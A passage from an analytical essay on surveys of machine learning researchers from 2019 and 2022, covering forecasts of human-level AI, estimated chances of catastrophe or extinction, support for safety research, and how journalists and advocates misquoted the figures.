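The main forecast had an easier target than in 2016, since machines only had to beat the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Zhang and colleagues took the tasks from O\*NET, a widely used database of what current occupations involve, and fixed the human standard at its 2019 level. They also dropped the requirement that machines be cheaper than human workers.

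The 289 new respondents with usable answers gave an aggregate 50% chance of this by 2060. When Zhang's team analysed the 2016 answers in the same way, they got 2058. The difference was not statistically significant, and the team concluded that researchers' expectations had been stable.

The new target leaves out the hardest tasks and ignores cost, so if researchers had kept the same views and taken the definition seriously, they should have forecast an earlier date than in 2016. They may have paid little attention to the details and answered a general question about human-level AI, as Toby Walsh's respondents may have done in 2017. Or they may have become more cautious since 2016, enough to roughly cancel the effect of the easier target. The new question also dropped the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, which might have made the forecasts slightly later.

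Each respondent again got either the fixed-probabilities or the fixed-years framing, and again the first produced earlier dates. Zhang and her colleagues reported that it shortened the expected wait by 57%. This seems to be a slip. Their regression used the logarithm of the wait and gave a coefficient of −0.57, which has to go through the exponential function:

e^(−0.57) ≈ 0.57.

The wait was therefore 43% shorter in the fixed-probabilities framing than in the other. The team warned that none of the significant results in their regressions would remain significant after correcting for the number of variables tested. Still, the effect was in the same direction as in 2016, and the headline date of 2060 again combines two groups who answered quite differently.

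### Another way to combine the forecasts

Grace's team had averaged the heights of everyone's curves in each year. Zhang's team used what they called the median-parameters method. They too fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers, which gave each person a shape k and a scale θ. But then they took the median of all the shapes and the median of all the scales, and drew a single curve from those two numbers:

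F(t) = G(t; median of k₁ … kₙ, median of θ₁ … θₙ),

where G is the gamma curve's height after t years.

An example shows the difference. Suppose three researchers' curves all have a shape of 2, with scales of 6, 24 and 96 years. They reach a 50% chance of human-level AI after about 10, 40 and 161 years respectively. The median scale is 24, so the median-parameters curve is the same as the middle researcher's:

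| Years from now | Researcher A | Researcher B | Researcher C | Average of the curves | Median parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 1% | 19% | 7% |
| 40 | 99% | 50% | 7% | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 92% | 28% | 73% | 92% |

The two methods give nearly the same result at 40 years but different results at 10 and 100. Averaging preserves some of Researcher A's belief that the machines may arrive soon and some of Researcher C's belief that they may take centuries. Using the median parameters discards both, so the curve is steeper and the group looks more certain than it was.

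The 2016 answers show the same pattern. Switching from averaging to the new method moved the date for a 50% chance only slightly, from 2061 to 2058, but moved the date for a 10% chance from 2025 to 2032. The second change matters more to anyone who wants to prepare for an early arrival.

Zhang and her colleagues had preregistered a plan to average the curves. They switched to the median-parameters method because they had seen evidence that it gives more accurate forecasts and because a few extreme answers affect it less. In the 2016 data, for example, the mean wait for a 90% chance was over 11,000 years among people who answered in both years under the fixed-probabilities framing, while the median was 97. The team also ran the planned analysis, which gave nearly the same 50% date for 2019.

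Which method is better depends partly on why one thinks the researchers disagree. Discounting the extreme forecasts makes sense if they are mostly careless answers. But if the researchers who give them have good reasons that others lack, a reader who cannot tell who is right should stay as uncertain as the averaged curve implies.

The new method also has a weakness, because the median shape and the median scale may come from different people. A gamma curve's average wait is its shape multiplied by its scale. If three people have shapes of 1, 2 and 8 and scales of 80, 10 and 20 years, their average waits are 80, 20 and 160 years. The median shape is 2 and the median scale is 20, which gives a curve with an average wait of 40 years. That is half the median person's 80 years, and it matches none of the three forecasts. The error need not be this large in real data, and the close agreement on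 the 50% date in 2019 suggests that it was smaller here.

### The people who answered twice

The recontacted panel avoids some of these difficulties. Its members got the same definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the same framing as in 2016. Of the 84 who replied, the team could match 49 to usable forecasts from both years. Their aggregate 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little over three years.

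With so few people, this shift may have been chance. Zhang's team ran two tests and got p-values of 0.10 and 0.11, which means that if nothing systematic had changed between the surveys, a shift at least this large would turn up about one time in ten. The usual threshold for statistical significance is one in twenty.

The shift came almost entirely from one of the two framings:

| Framing | Question | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 |
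|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities (27 people) | Years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| | Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| | Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| Fixed years (22 people) | Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| | Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| | Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

People who named years hardly changed their answers overall, and their median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI became shorter. People who named probabilities more than halved the chance they gave to HLMI within 40 years. If their views had stayed the same, that chance should have risen slightly, since the 40-year window ended three years later in the 2019 survey than in the 2016 one. The change in this group had a p-value of 0.03, which is significant by the usual threshold but narrowly misses significance after correcting for testing both groups.

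The panel thus offers weak support for the idea that researchers had become more cautious, and that this did not show in the main sample because its definition was easier to meet. In 2019 the panel's date for the harder target was 2076, 16 years later than the new respondents' date of 2060 for the easier one. But the panel was not representative of the field either, because people who had studied in Asia, who tended to expect HLMI sooner, were less likely to reply again. The comparison between 2062 and 2076 at least involves the same people, unlike the comparison between 2060 and 2076.

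### Nearer milestones

Forecasts of narrower achievements seemed to move the other way. The team asked again about 18 of the 2016 survey's tasks, which they called milestones, and the new respondents gave earlier 50% dates for 13 of them. The date for an AI system to write a New York Times best-seller came forward from 2059 to 2034, with both years' answers combined by the median-parameters method. The date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, came forward by 29 years.

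Zhang and colleagues considered the earlier date especially striking because they had used a stricter definition of a milestone. In 2016 a milestone only had to be feasible for a leading laboratory, while in 2019 somebody had to achieve it and make it public. They argued that beliefs must therefore have changed.

Another change in the questions makes this less certain. In the fixed-years framing, Grace's team had asked how likely most milestones were within 10, 20 and 50 years, while Zhang's team asked about 1, 5 and 10 years. Nearer dates might suggest to respondents that the events are near. They also provide no data for fitting the curve beyond the tenth year, so a 50% date in 2034 may be an extrapolation. In the panel's fixed-probabilities group, which this change could not have affected, forecasts for the milestones became later between 2016 and 2019, although the higher bar might explain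 that. The evidence that researchers expected faster progress on these tasks is therefore mixed, and the team's statistical tests on the main samples gave conflicting results.

Two of the 2016 milestones had been reached by the time the paper appeared in 2022. The program Pluribus beat top players at poker in July 2019, about two years before the 2016 respondents' 50% date. DeepMind's Agent57 surpassed a human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020. The 2016 respondents' 50% date for that milestone was late 2033, and the 2019 respondents' was 2024, even though they answered only about six months before the announcement. Researchers seem too cautious on these two milestones, but the 2016 forecasts across all the milestones implied that about four would be reached by January 2022. The actual total of two was well within the expected range, given how uncertain the forecasts were.

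A respondent's dates for the milestones had no detectable relationship to their date for human-level AI. Respondents who expected machines to write best-selling novels and prove publishable theorems within a few years were no more likely than others to expect human-level AI soon. If respondents had based their long-range forecasts on an expectation of steady progress through such tasks, the two sets of dates should have been correlated.

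### A 2% chance of the worst outcome

The team also repeated the five-outcome question, and 373 people answered it, counting both the new respondents and the panel. The median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI, such as human extinction, was 2%, down from 5% in 2016:

| Effect of HLMI on humanity | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% |
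| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% |

This makes researchers look less than half as worried about catastrophe as before, but the means changed much less. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 9% to 7%, while that of an "on balance bad" outcome rose from 14% to 16%, so the combined mean stayed at 23%. Some probability seems to have moved from the worst outcome to the milder one.

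The median can also shift when only a modest number of answers near zero change. People tend to write round numbers such as 0%, 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median can drop from 5% to 2% if some of them choose 1% instead of 5%. The mean stayed at 7% because some respondents still gave the worst outcome far more than 2%. In contrast, 11% of respondents put all their probability on the two good outcomes.

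The easier definition may account for some of the difference. Most of these respondents were considering machines that could do 90% of tasks better than a typical worker, which sound less dangerous than machines that can do every task better than anyone. To test this, Zhang's team scored each person's answer from −2, for certainty of an extremely bad outcome, to 2, for certainty of an extremely good one. The average was 0.63 under the new definition and 0.48 under the old one. The difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant, and the old definition was given to the panel rather than to a random part of the sample.

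The whole 2019 sample scored 0.59 on this scale, compared with 0.52 in 2016. This change was not significant either. Among the 68 people who answered the question in both years, the average went from 0.48 to 0.47.

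## The 2022 survey: extinction estimates and support for safety research

In the summer of 2022, Katja Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun of AI Impacts gave the 2016 questionnaire, with very few changes, to a new set of machine learning researchers. Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were similar to those in 2016, but respondents were more worried. On average they gave an extremely bad outcome a 14% chance, up from 9%, and 69% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49%. Some respondents also answered new questions about human extinction.

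### An old questionnaire and a new sample

AI Impacts started with a random subset of the researchers who published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and emailed the roughly 4,271 whose addresses it could find. Between 12 June and 3 August, 738 of them replied, some only in part, for a response rate of 17%. The answers predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November and the burst of public attention that followed.

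The form took about 15 minutes. As in 2016, the invitation described the subject only in broad terms. Most people were offered payment for answering, which was $50 in the final round, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). Respondents again got a random selection of the questions, except that participants from 2016 or 2019 got questions they had answered before, so that AI Impacts could compare their views over time.

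Unlike Baobao Zhang's team in 2019, AI Impacts kept the 2016 definitions of HLMI and safety research. A change in the answers too large to be explained by chance would therefore mean either that researchers had changed their minds or that a different kind of researcher had replied.

### Dates that hardly moved

The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 36.6 years, or by 2059, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. AI Impacts described the timeline as "about eight years shorter", which makes the change sound larger than it was. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only two years earlier.

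As in 2016, the answer depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who were given probabilities and estimated the years gave an aggregate forecast of 29 years, while those who were given years and estimated the probabilities gave 46. This 17-year difference was far larger than the change since 2016.

The headline date also left out everyone who had answered about full automation of labor, because AI Impacts had not yet analysed their answers. It acknowledged that 2059 was therefore probably early compared with an estimate from the whole survey. Grace and colleagues later filled the gap. They also moved the HLMI date to 2060 after small improvements to their code and data cleaning:

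| Event | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labor | 2036 | 2050 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 |

Three of the four dates were later in 2022 than in 2016. The 50% date for full automation is the least reliable, since only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, and it is so far ahead that small differences in the fitted curves can shift it by decades. But the table provides no evidence that researchers in mid-2022 expected machines to outperform people much sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had.

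Respondents' views on what would follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also changed little between 2016 and 2022. The median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI stayed at 10%, while the median for within 30 years rose from 50% to 60%. After reading the argument for an intelligence explosion, 54% of respondents in 2022 thought it was at least about as likely as not to be broadly correct, compared with 51% in 2016.

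### A steady median and a rising mean

The five-outcome question, which 559 people answered, produced a less stable picture:

| Effect of HLMI on humanity | Median, 2016 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2016 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 27% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 20% | 30% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 15% | 20% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 14% | 17% |
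| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 9% | 14% |

The median for the worst outcome had not changed, but its mean had risen by more than half. Ten invented answers show how a median of 5% and a mean of 14% can come from the same people:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30, 67

The two middle answers are both 5, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 140, so the mean is 14%. The last person's answer, 67, makes up nearly half of that total. If that person had said 17, the mean would have been 9%, as in 2016, and the median would still have been 5%.

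Something similar happened in the real data. AI Impacts found that the share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 50% chance had grown from 3% to 9%. If those extra six people in every hundred had moved from 5% to 70%, for example, they alone would have raised the mean by

0.06 × 65 ≈ 4 percentage points,

which is most of the increase. At the other end, 25% of respondents gave the worst outcome no chance at all. The typical respondent's 5% therefore describes a group in which a quarter saw no danger and nearly one in ten thought disaster at least as likely as not.

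The median was again 5% in 2022, but 48% of the 559 people who answered gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. If about a dozen more had chosen 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the higher mean. The mean rose by five percentage points, and its standard error in 2022 was roughly one point if the answers were about as spread out as those to the new extinction questions. Researchers may have changed their minds, or more of the worried ones may have replied. The mean was back at 9% in the much larger 2023 survey, so the 2022 rise may not reflect a lasting change.

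Respondents in 2022 gave the two bad outcomes a combined mean probability of 31%, up from 23%. Müller and Bostrom had found the same figure a decade earlier, but in a group that Toby Walsh thought drew too heavily on an AGI conference. The 2022 respondents were authors from ordinary machine learning conferences.

### Two questions about extinction

Because "extremely bad" could also cover lesser disasters, Grace added two questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause this (the broad question), and the other for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would (the control question). In the questionnaire that AI Impacts published, each question has a single blank for a percentage and sets no deadline.

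Different random parts of the sample got the two questions. Grace and colleagues give the number of people who answered each, and the results when they repeated both questions in 2023:

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Year | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Human inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
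| Human inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

In 2022, only a fifth of the 738 respondents answered the broad question, and slightly more answered the control question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods explains that the survey software showed most questions to only a fraction of respondents, so the low counts don't necessarily mean that most people skipped the question because it mentioned extinction. In 2023, the year for which AI Impacts gives figures, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

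A random fifth of the respondents should resemble the rest, but estimates based on it are imprecise. The mean of 15.7% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, not counting any bias from people who didn't respond to the survey. The answers also varied widely, with the middle half spanning 19 percentage points on the broad question and 29 on the control question.

The mean on the broad question was slightly higher than the 14% for "extremely bad" on the five-outcome question, although there was some reason to expect lower figures on the new questions. They were not conditional on HLMI existing, as the five-outcome question was, and they excluded milder disasters. The mean may have been higher because some respondents were thinking of disasters caused by AI that falls short of HLMI. It may also be easier to write a large number in a single blank than in one of five that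 must add up to 100%.

The new wording is also ambiguous, because it covers both literal extinction and disempowerment. Disempowerment would include a world where people survive but permanently lose any say over their future, and respondents didn't have to divide their probability between the two. AI Impacts thinks the share for extinction may be low, because some respondents mentioned other dangers in their comments and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. The 5% is therefore only an upper limit on the median respondent's probability of extinction.

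### Why the narrower danger cannot be the likelier one

Disaster through loss of control is one of the ways in which AI could cause a disaster. Others include a government or a terrorist group using a perfectly obedient system to kill on a vast scale. For any one person, then,

chance of disaster from AI = chance of disaster through loss of control + chance of disaster from AI in any other way.

The median answer was 5% for the total extinction risk from AI, but 10% for the risk from loss of control alone. These answers are inconsistent because the total includes the risk from loss of control and so cannot be smaller than it.

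Different people answered the two questions, so it is possible that no respondent made this mistake. Grace thought that might be the whole explanation, since the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. Suppose that 48% of researchers would answer either question with 10% or more, as they did for "extremely bad" in 2022, and that nearly all the others would say 5% or less. A random group of 162 would then have a median of 10% about three times in ten by chance. With two groups with the same range of views, the control question would have a median of 10% and the broad one a median of 5% about one time in five.

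The means are a better test because they don't jump from one round number to another in this way. In 2022 they differed by 4.8 points, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve, so noise was a reasonable explanation on that evidence alone. But the 2023 survey, with several times as many respondents, produced the same two medians. The gap between the means was smaller, at 3.2 points, but with samples of that size chance would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in a hundred. Noise may have exaggerated the gap in 2022, but it is unlikely to explain why the gap appeared again in 2023.

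AI Impacts also mentioned the representativeness heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how well it fits a mental picture. Adding detail to a story can make it fit the picture better, even though each detail makes the story less probable. The control question describes a familiar way for AI advances to end in catastrophe, while people asked the broad question have to think of one themselves and may not find a convincing one.

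Two other readings would have the same effect. Some respondents may have taken the control question to mean "if humans cannot control advanced AI, how likely is disaster?" Someone who sees a 20% chance of losing control, and a 30% chance of disaster if that happens, might then answer 30% when the correct answer is 6%. Others may have blamed a failure of control on humans rather than on "AI advances", and so left it out of their answer to the broad question.

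The vividness of the stated cause seems the most likely of these explanations, but the survey did not test it. AI Impacts could test it by asking another random group about an equally specific cause, such as deliberate misuse. If vividness is responsible, that group's estimates should also be higher than expected from that cause's share of the total.

This inconsistency makes it hard to settle on one number. If the answers to the control question reflect what researchers think after considering a specific danger, their estimate of the total risk should be at least 10%, so 5% is too low. If the broad question is the better guide, 10% is too high for loss of control. Anyone who quotes 10% as researchers' overall estimate is using the higher of two inconsistent answers, and that answer was about only part of the risk.

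### Whether 5% means one in twenty

A more basic doubt is whether people who write "5%" for such an event believe it is that likely. Grace and colleagues point to an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who got the question in another form.

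If AI researchers reacted in the same way, the survey's percentages would mean very little. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt it:

- Someone who really believes in a chance of one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0% or 1%.
- Many respondents gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it would be strange if all of these were failed attempts to express a tiny chance.
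- In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher figures. People who have thought more about the subject have presumably met more examples of unlikely events, so their figures should have been lower.

The last argument is weaker than it looks, because people who already find AI alarming are more likely to spend time thinking about it. The argument about whole numbers addresses only rounding. The graduates in Karger's experiment may have had no definite probability in mind and taken their idea of a small number from the examples. The same could be true of many respondents near the median, but probably not of the 9% who gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 50%.

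Nobody had tried the lightning examples on machine learning researchers, who use probabilities in their work and may be harder to sway. But the control question had already shown that a few extra words could raise their answers.

### More support for safety research

Respondents in 2022 read the same definition of AI safety research as in 2016, with the same four examples, and AI Impacts compared the answers on how much society should prioritise it:

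| Priority compared with the present | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% |
| More | 35% | 35% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% |

In total, 69% chose "more" or "much more", up from 49% (the 2016 paper had given 47% or 48%). The whole increase was in "much more", and "about the same" fell by nearly as much. Many people may have moved directly from "about the same" to "much more", but the totals would be the same if one group had moved from "about the same" to "more" while a group of similar size moved from "more" to "much more".

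Zhang's team had found 68% support in 2019 with a much broader definition of safety research. The 2022 respondents read the stricter definition and supported safety research just as strongly, so the difference in definitions cannot explain the whole rise since 2016. Some of the growth that Zhang's team saw in 2019 was probably real, though support could have grown mostly between 2019 and 2022.

Respondents again judged how much priority safety research should get relative to its current level. If they knew that the field had grown since 2016, asking for more was a stronger demand than it had been then. But they may have only heard more about the dangers and felt that safety work was falling further behind.

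### Russell's argument six years later

Scott Alexander and Peter McCluskey had puzzled over the 2016 answers about Stuart Russell's argument, because most respondents called the problem important but less valuable to work on than others. By 2022 answers to all three questions about the argument had shifted:

| Answer about Russell's problem | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem, or not an important one | 30% | 18% |
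| Very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% |
| Less valuable to work on today than other problems | 63% | 40% |
| More valuable to work on today than other problems | 8% | 27% |
| Easier than other problems | 26% | 14% |
| Harder than other problems | 33% | 57% |

If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of respondents in 2016 must have thought the problem important but less valuable to work on than other problems. By 2022 that minimum had fallen to 22%. The share who placed the problem among the most important in the field had quadrupled, and the share who thought it more valuable to work on than other problems had more than tripled.

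Still, 40% of respondents considered work on this problem less valuable than other AI research, while 27% considered it more valuable. Safety research is a much broader field, and the share who wanted society to give it more priority was more than double that 27%.

The idea that researchers were calm because the problem looked easy fits the 2022 answers even worse than the 2016 ones. McCluskey's preferred explanation, that the work would become easier later, fits the change better, since the share who thought the work less valuable "today" had fallen by 23 points. But people who think the work can wait should change their minds as the danger comes closer, and the 2022 respondents did not see HLMI as much closer. They may have stopped thinking of Russell's problem as one for HLMI alone, or they may just have heard the argument more often, but the published totals are not enough to tell which.

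Between 2016 and 2022, the surveyed researchers' estimated date for HLMI moved by a year or two, while their support for safety research rose by 20 percentage points. This also counts against the link Oren Etzioni drew between distant dates and low risk.

### What language researchers found plausible

Another survey in 2022 covered the danger from AI but did not collect probabilities. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reported the views of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues modelled it on a survey of philosophers, and asked respondents what they believed and what they thought their colleagues believed.

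In May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey. Michael and colleagues counted only the 327 who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 people who met that condition. They had promised to give $10 to charity for each respondent and had advertised openly, through a mailing list, on Twitter and at a conference in Dublin, which made the sample less controlled than AI Impacts'. Over a third of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter, and 58% were from the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's professional association.

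Respondents answered "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree" to roughly thirty statements. Of those who chose one of these answers, 36% agreed or weakly agreed that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Respondents could also call a question ill-posed, or say that they knew too little or preferred not to answer. Fewer than a fifth did so on any given question, so the share of all respondents who agreed was between 29% and 36%. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority (53%).

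This 36% doesn't show that NLP researchers were less worried than AI Impacts' respondents, 48% of whom gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, because "plausible" has no fixed probability. Among the ten people in the invented example above, eight give the worst outcome some chance, six at least 5%, four at least 10% and three at least 20%. If those ten had to say whether the outcome was plausible, anything from 30% to 80% of them might agree, depending on how high a probability they required.

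The events were also different. An all-out nuclear war might leave most of humanity alive, so more people should agree that AI could cause a catastrophe on that scale than that it could cause extinction. Two other differences should reduce agreement. The statement was limited to "this century", while the five-outcome question had no deadline, and it referred to decisions made by AI systems, which leaves out people who use AI as a weapon. The statement also didn't tell respondents to assume that HLMI would exist.

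Many respondents disliked the statement. Some said they would have agreed with something less extreme than nuclear war, and Michael and colleagues concluded that 36% was an underestimate of those seriously concerned about the negative effects of AI. That conclusion is fair if "negative effects" includes much smaller harms, but that is a different question from the one the survey asked. Others objected that AI systems do not make decisions, because every "decision" can be traced to people who chose the data, the design and the use. Someone with that view could disagree with the statement and still expect a catastrophe.

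Other answers show that respondents could doubt a catastrophe and still consider AI important. On the same terms, 73% agreed that automation through AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and 58% agreed that understanding artificial general intelligence and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "artificial general intelligence" undefined, so respondents had to supply their own meaning.

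The NLP survey is too different from AI Impacts' to confirm its 5% or 14% figures, but it makes the concern harder to dismiss as a product of one questionnaire. Its organisers came from university departments of computer science and linguistics. It covered topics from peer review to the carbon footprint of large models, and only one of its statements was about catastrophe, so few people can have taken part mainly to express fear of AI. Even so, about a third of those who took a side found a disaster on the scale of nuclear war plausible.

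## How the 2022 figures were cited by advocates and sceptics

In 2023 columnists, campaigners and critics cited the 2022 survey in arguments about what governments should do. They had little published material to draw on. AI Impacts had posted the first results on its website on 3 August 2022, the day it stopped accepting answers, and warned that they were preliminary and had "a higher than usual chance of inaccuracy". The next day Stein-Perlman (2022), one of the analysts, shared Katja Grace's announcement in *2022 AI expert survey results*. The announcement also described the report as preliminary.

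The press took up the survey after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By late May 2023 AI Impacts had listed ten notable citations, nine of them from that year. Five had appeared in The New York Times, including columns by Ezra Klein and David Wallace-Wells, and others in The Economist, Vox, Politico and Bloomberg. Grace and her colleagues did not publish a paper on the survey until January 2024. Before then, anyone who wanted to check a figure had to use the web page, the anonymised data or a few blog posts. One of these posts, published on 8 March 2023, showed every respondent's answer to the five-outcome question so readers could see the spread behind the 5% median.

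### "Half of AI researchers"

Several writers mixed up three of the survey's results, two of which involve both "half" and "10%". On the five-outcome question, 48% of 559 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. On the control question, about human inability to control advanced AI, the median of 162 answers was 10%, so at least half of those people gave 10% or more. But on the broad question, about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, the median of 149 answers was 5%.

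On 24 March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari published an op-ed in The New York Times with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology. They described the respondents as "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". They wrote that half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance that future AI systems would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment.

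Their description of the respondents was wrong, because AI Impacts chose people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, regardless of eminence or employer. In the 2016 survey, which drew on the same two conferences, 82% of respondents worked in academia.

The figure is harder to judge. The op-ed's wording is closest to the broad question, since it covers future AI in general and does not mention a failure of control. The median of the 149 answers to that question was 5%, so at least 75 people gave 5% or less and at most 74 gave 10% or more. That is just under half at most, and possibly well under half. The op-ed's figure fits the control question, but the op-ed leaves out the condition about control.

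The op-ed's figure could be defended as an inference, since the total risk from AI cannot be smaller than the risk from loss of control. But the op-ed presented it as something respondents had "stated", and the respondents whom AI Impacts asked about AI as a whole did not give that answer.

Newspapers and websites then copied the op-ed. Three weeks later, Stuff's *Hold your AI horses experts warn* (2023) repeated its sentence about extinction and attributed it to a survey of 700 academics and researchers. Neither the op-ed nor the Stuff article mentioned that fewer than a quarter of the 738 respondents had answered the question behind the figure.

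Harris was more accurate when he spoke. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* quotes him as saying in a presentation that "50 percent of AI researchers" saw at least a 10% chance of extinction "from our inability to control AI". This paraphrase was loose but not false, since he had the right question and the right number. He left out disempowerment and referred to researchers in general rather than the survey's respondents.

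The headline above his remarks left out the probability. Its literal claim is weak, because even someone who puts the chance at 1% believes that AI could cause extinction, and three quarters of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome more than a zero chance. But many readers will take "half believe AI could" to mean that half expect it. BroBible similarly altered a finding from the 2022 survey of language researchers, in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe "this century". It reported that 36% of AI scientists believed AI could do so "some day".

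Max Tegmark, a physicist and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, went further than Harris. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), an article for Time quoted by Futurism, he wrote that half of AI researchers put the chance of AI "causing human extinction" at 10% or more. The survey did not measure this, because no question asked about extinction alone. A respondent who gave 10% might have had mostly other disasters in mind, so the share who gave extinction itself at least a 10% chance could be much lower than half.

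Other errors mattered less. In January 2024, Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* combined "nearly half" from the five-outcome question with the broad question's wording about extinction and disempowerment, so it attributes to 559 people an answer to a question that most of them never saw. The effect on readers is probably small, because the two questions had the same median and similar means. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, matches the 48% to the right question and quotes its wording, but it calls the respondents "738 attendees" of the conferences, when they were authors and only 559 of them had answered the question.

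The Economist's *How generative models could go wrong* (2023) was brief but accurate in reporting that "the typical respondent" gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. "Typical" is a fair word for the median, and "such as" keeps extinction as an example. The notes to an episode of Klein's podcast were equally accurate about the 48%, referring to nearly half of the respondents, rather than of researchers, and to a long-run effect that would be "extremely bad".

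Even an accurate citation suggests more precision than the survey had. The control question had 162 respondents, so the reported half has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, or a range of roughly 42% to 58% of the kind of researcher who replies to such surveys. The 48% on the five-outcome question has a margin of about four points.

### From the odds to a policy

Harari, Harris and Raskin asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had said there was a 10% chance of a crash. They argued that nobody would board, yet technology companies were racing to put all of humanity on that plane. They concluded that the race to dominate the market "should not set the speed" of deploying AI (Fortune, 2023). Tegmark compared humanity to the public in the film *Don't Look Up*, who dismiss astronomers' warnings of an approaching comet.

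Others used the same survey to support different policies. AI Impacts' list includes articles by Sigal Samuel in Vox, who argued for slowing AI down; Noah Feldman in Bloomberg, who called regulation essential; and Samuel Hammond in Politico, who proposed a Manhattan Project for AI safety. A 5% or 10% chance of disaster does not by itself favour any of these policies over the others.

The common argument needs more than a probability. Let p be the chance of disaster if nothing changes, r the share of that chance that a policy would remove, L the loss in a disaster and C the cost of the policy. The policy is worth its cost if

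p × r × L > C.

The survey bears only on p. Suppose, for illustration, that a slowdown would remove a tenth of the risk, and count only the 8 billion or so people now alive. If p is 10%, and disaster means that everyone dies, the slowdown would save an average of

8 billion × 0.10 × 0.10 = 80 million lives.

If researchers' odds are ten times too high, a policy that reduces the risk would still save 8 million lives on average, which would justify making it very expensive. If the odds are a million times too high, it would save 80. Ezra Karger's experiment with college graduates is the reason to consider an error that large. The argument therefore still holds if the odds are poorly calibrated, but not if they carry no information. Even then, it might hold for someone who also counts future generations.

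Respondents may have written 5% to avoid ruling anything out, but they may also have written it to avoid sounding alarmist, in which case the odds would be too low.

Advocates who quoted the 5% median for an extremely bad outcome could have quoted a higher figure, the mean of 14%. Averaging is the natural way to pool the answers if each respondent is equally likely to be right. AI Impacts had pooled the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) this way to get its headline date of 2059, but summarised the risk with a median. Averaging gives more weight to the few respondents who were very worried, and whether that is right depends on whether they knew something the others did not.

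Not knowing r weakens the argument more than any error in p does. AI Impacts' published results for 2022 do not show whether respondents thought a slowdown would make disaster less likely. A slowdown might reduce the risk if researchers used the extra time to solve the problem of control, but it might not help, or might even make things worse, if only the more careful developers slowed down. The closest result is that 69% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, which supports Hammond's kind of proposal more directly than Samuel's.

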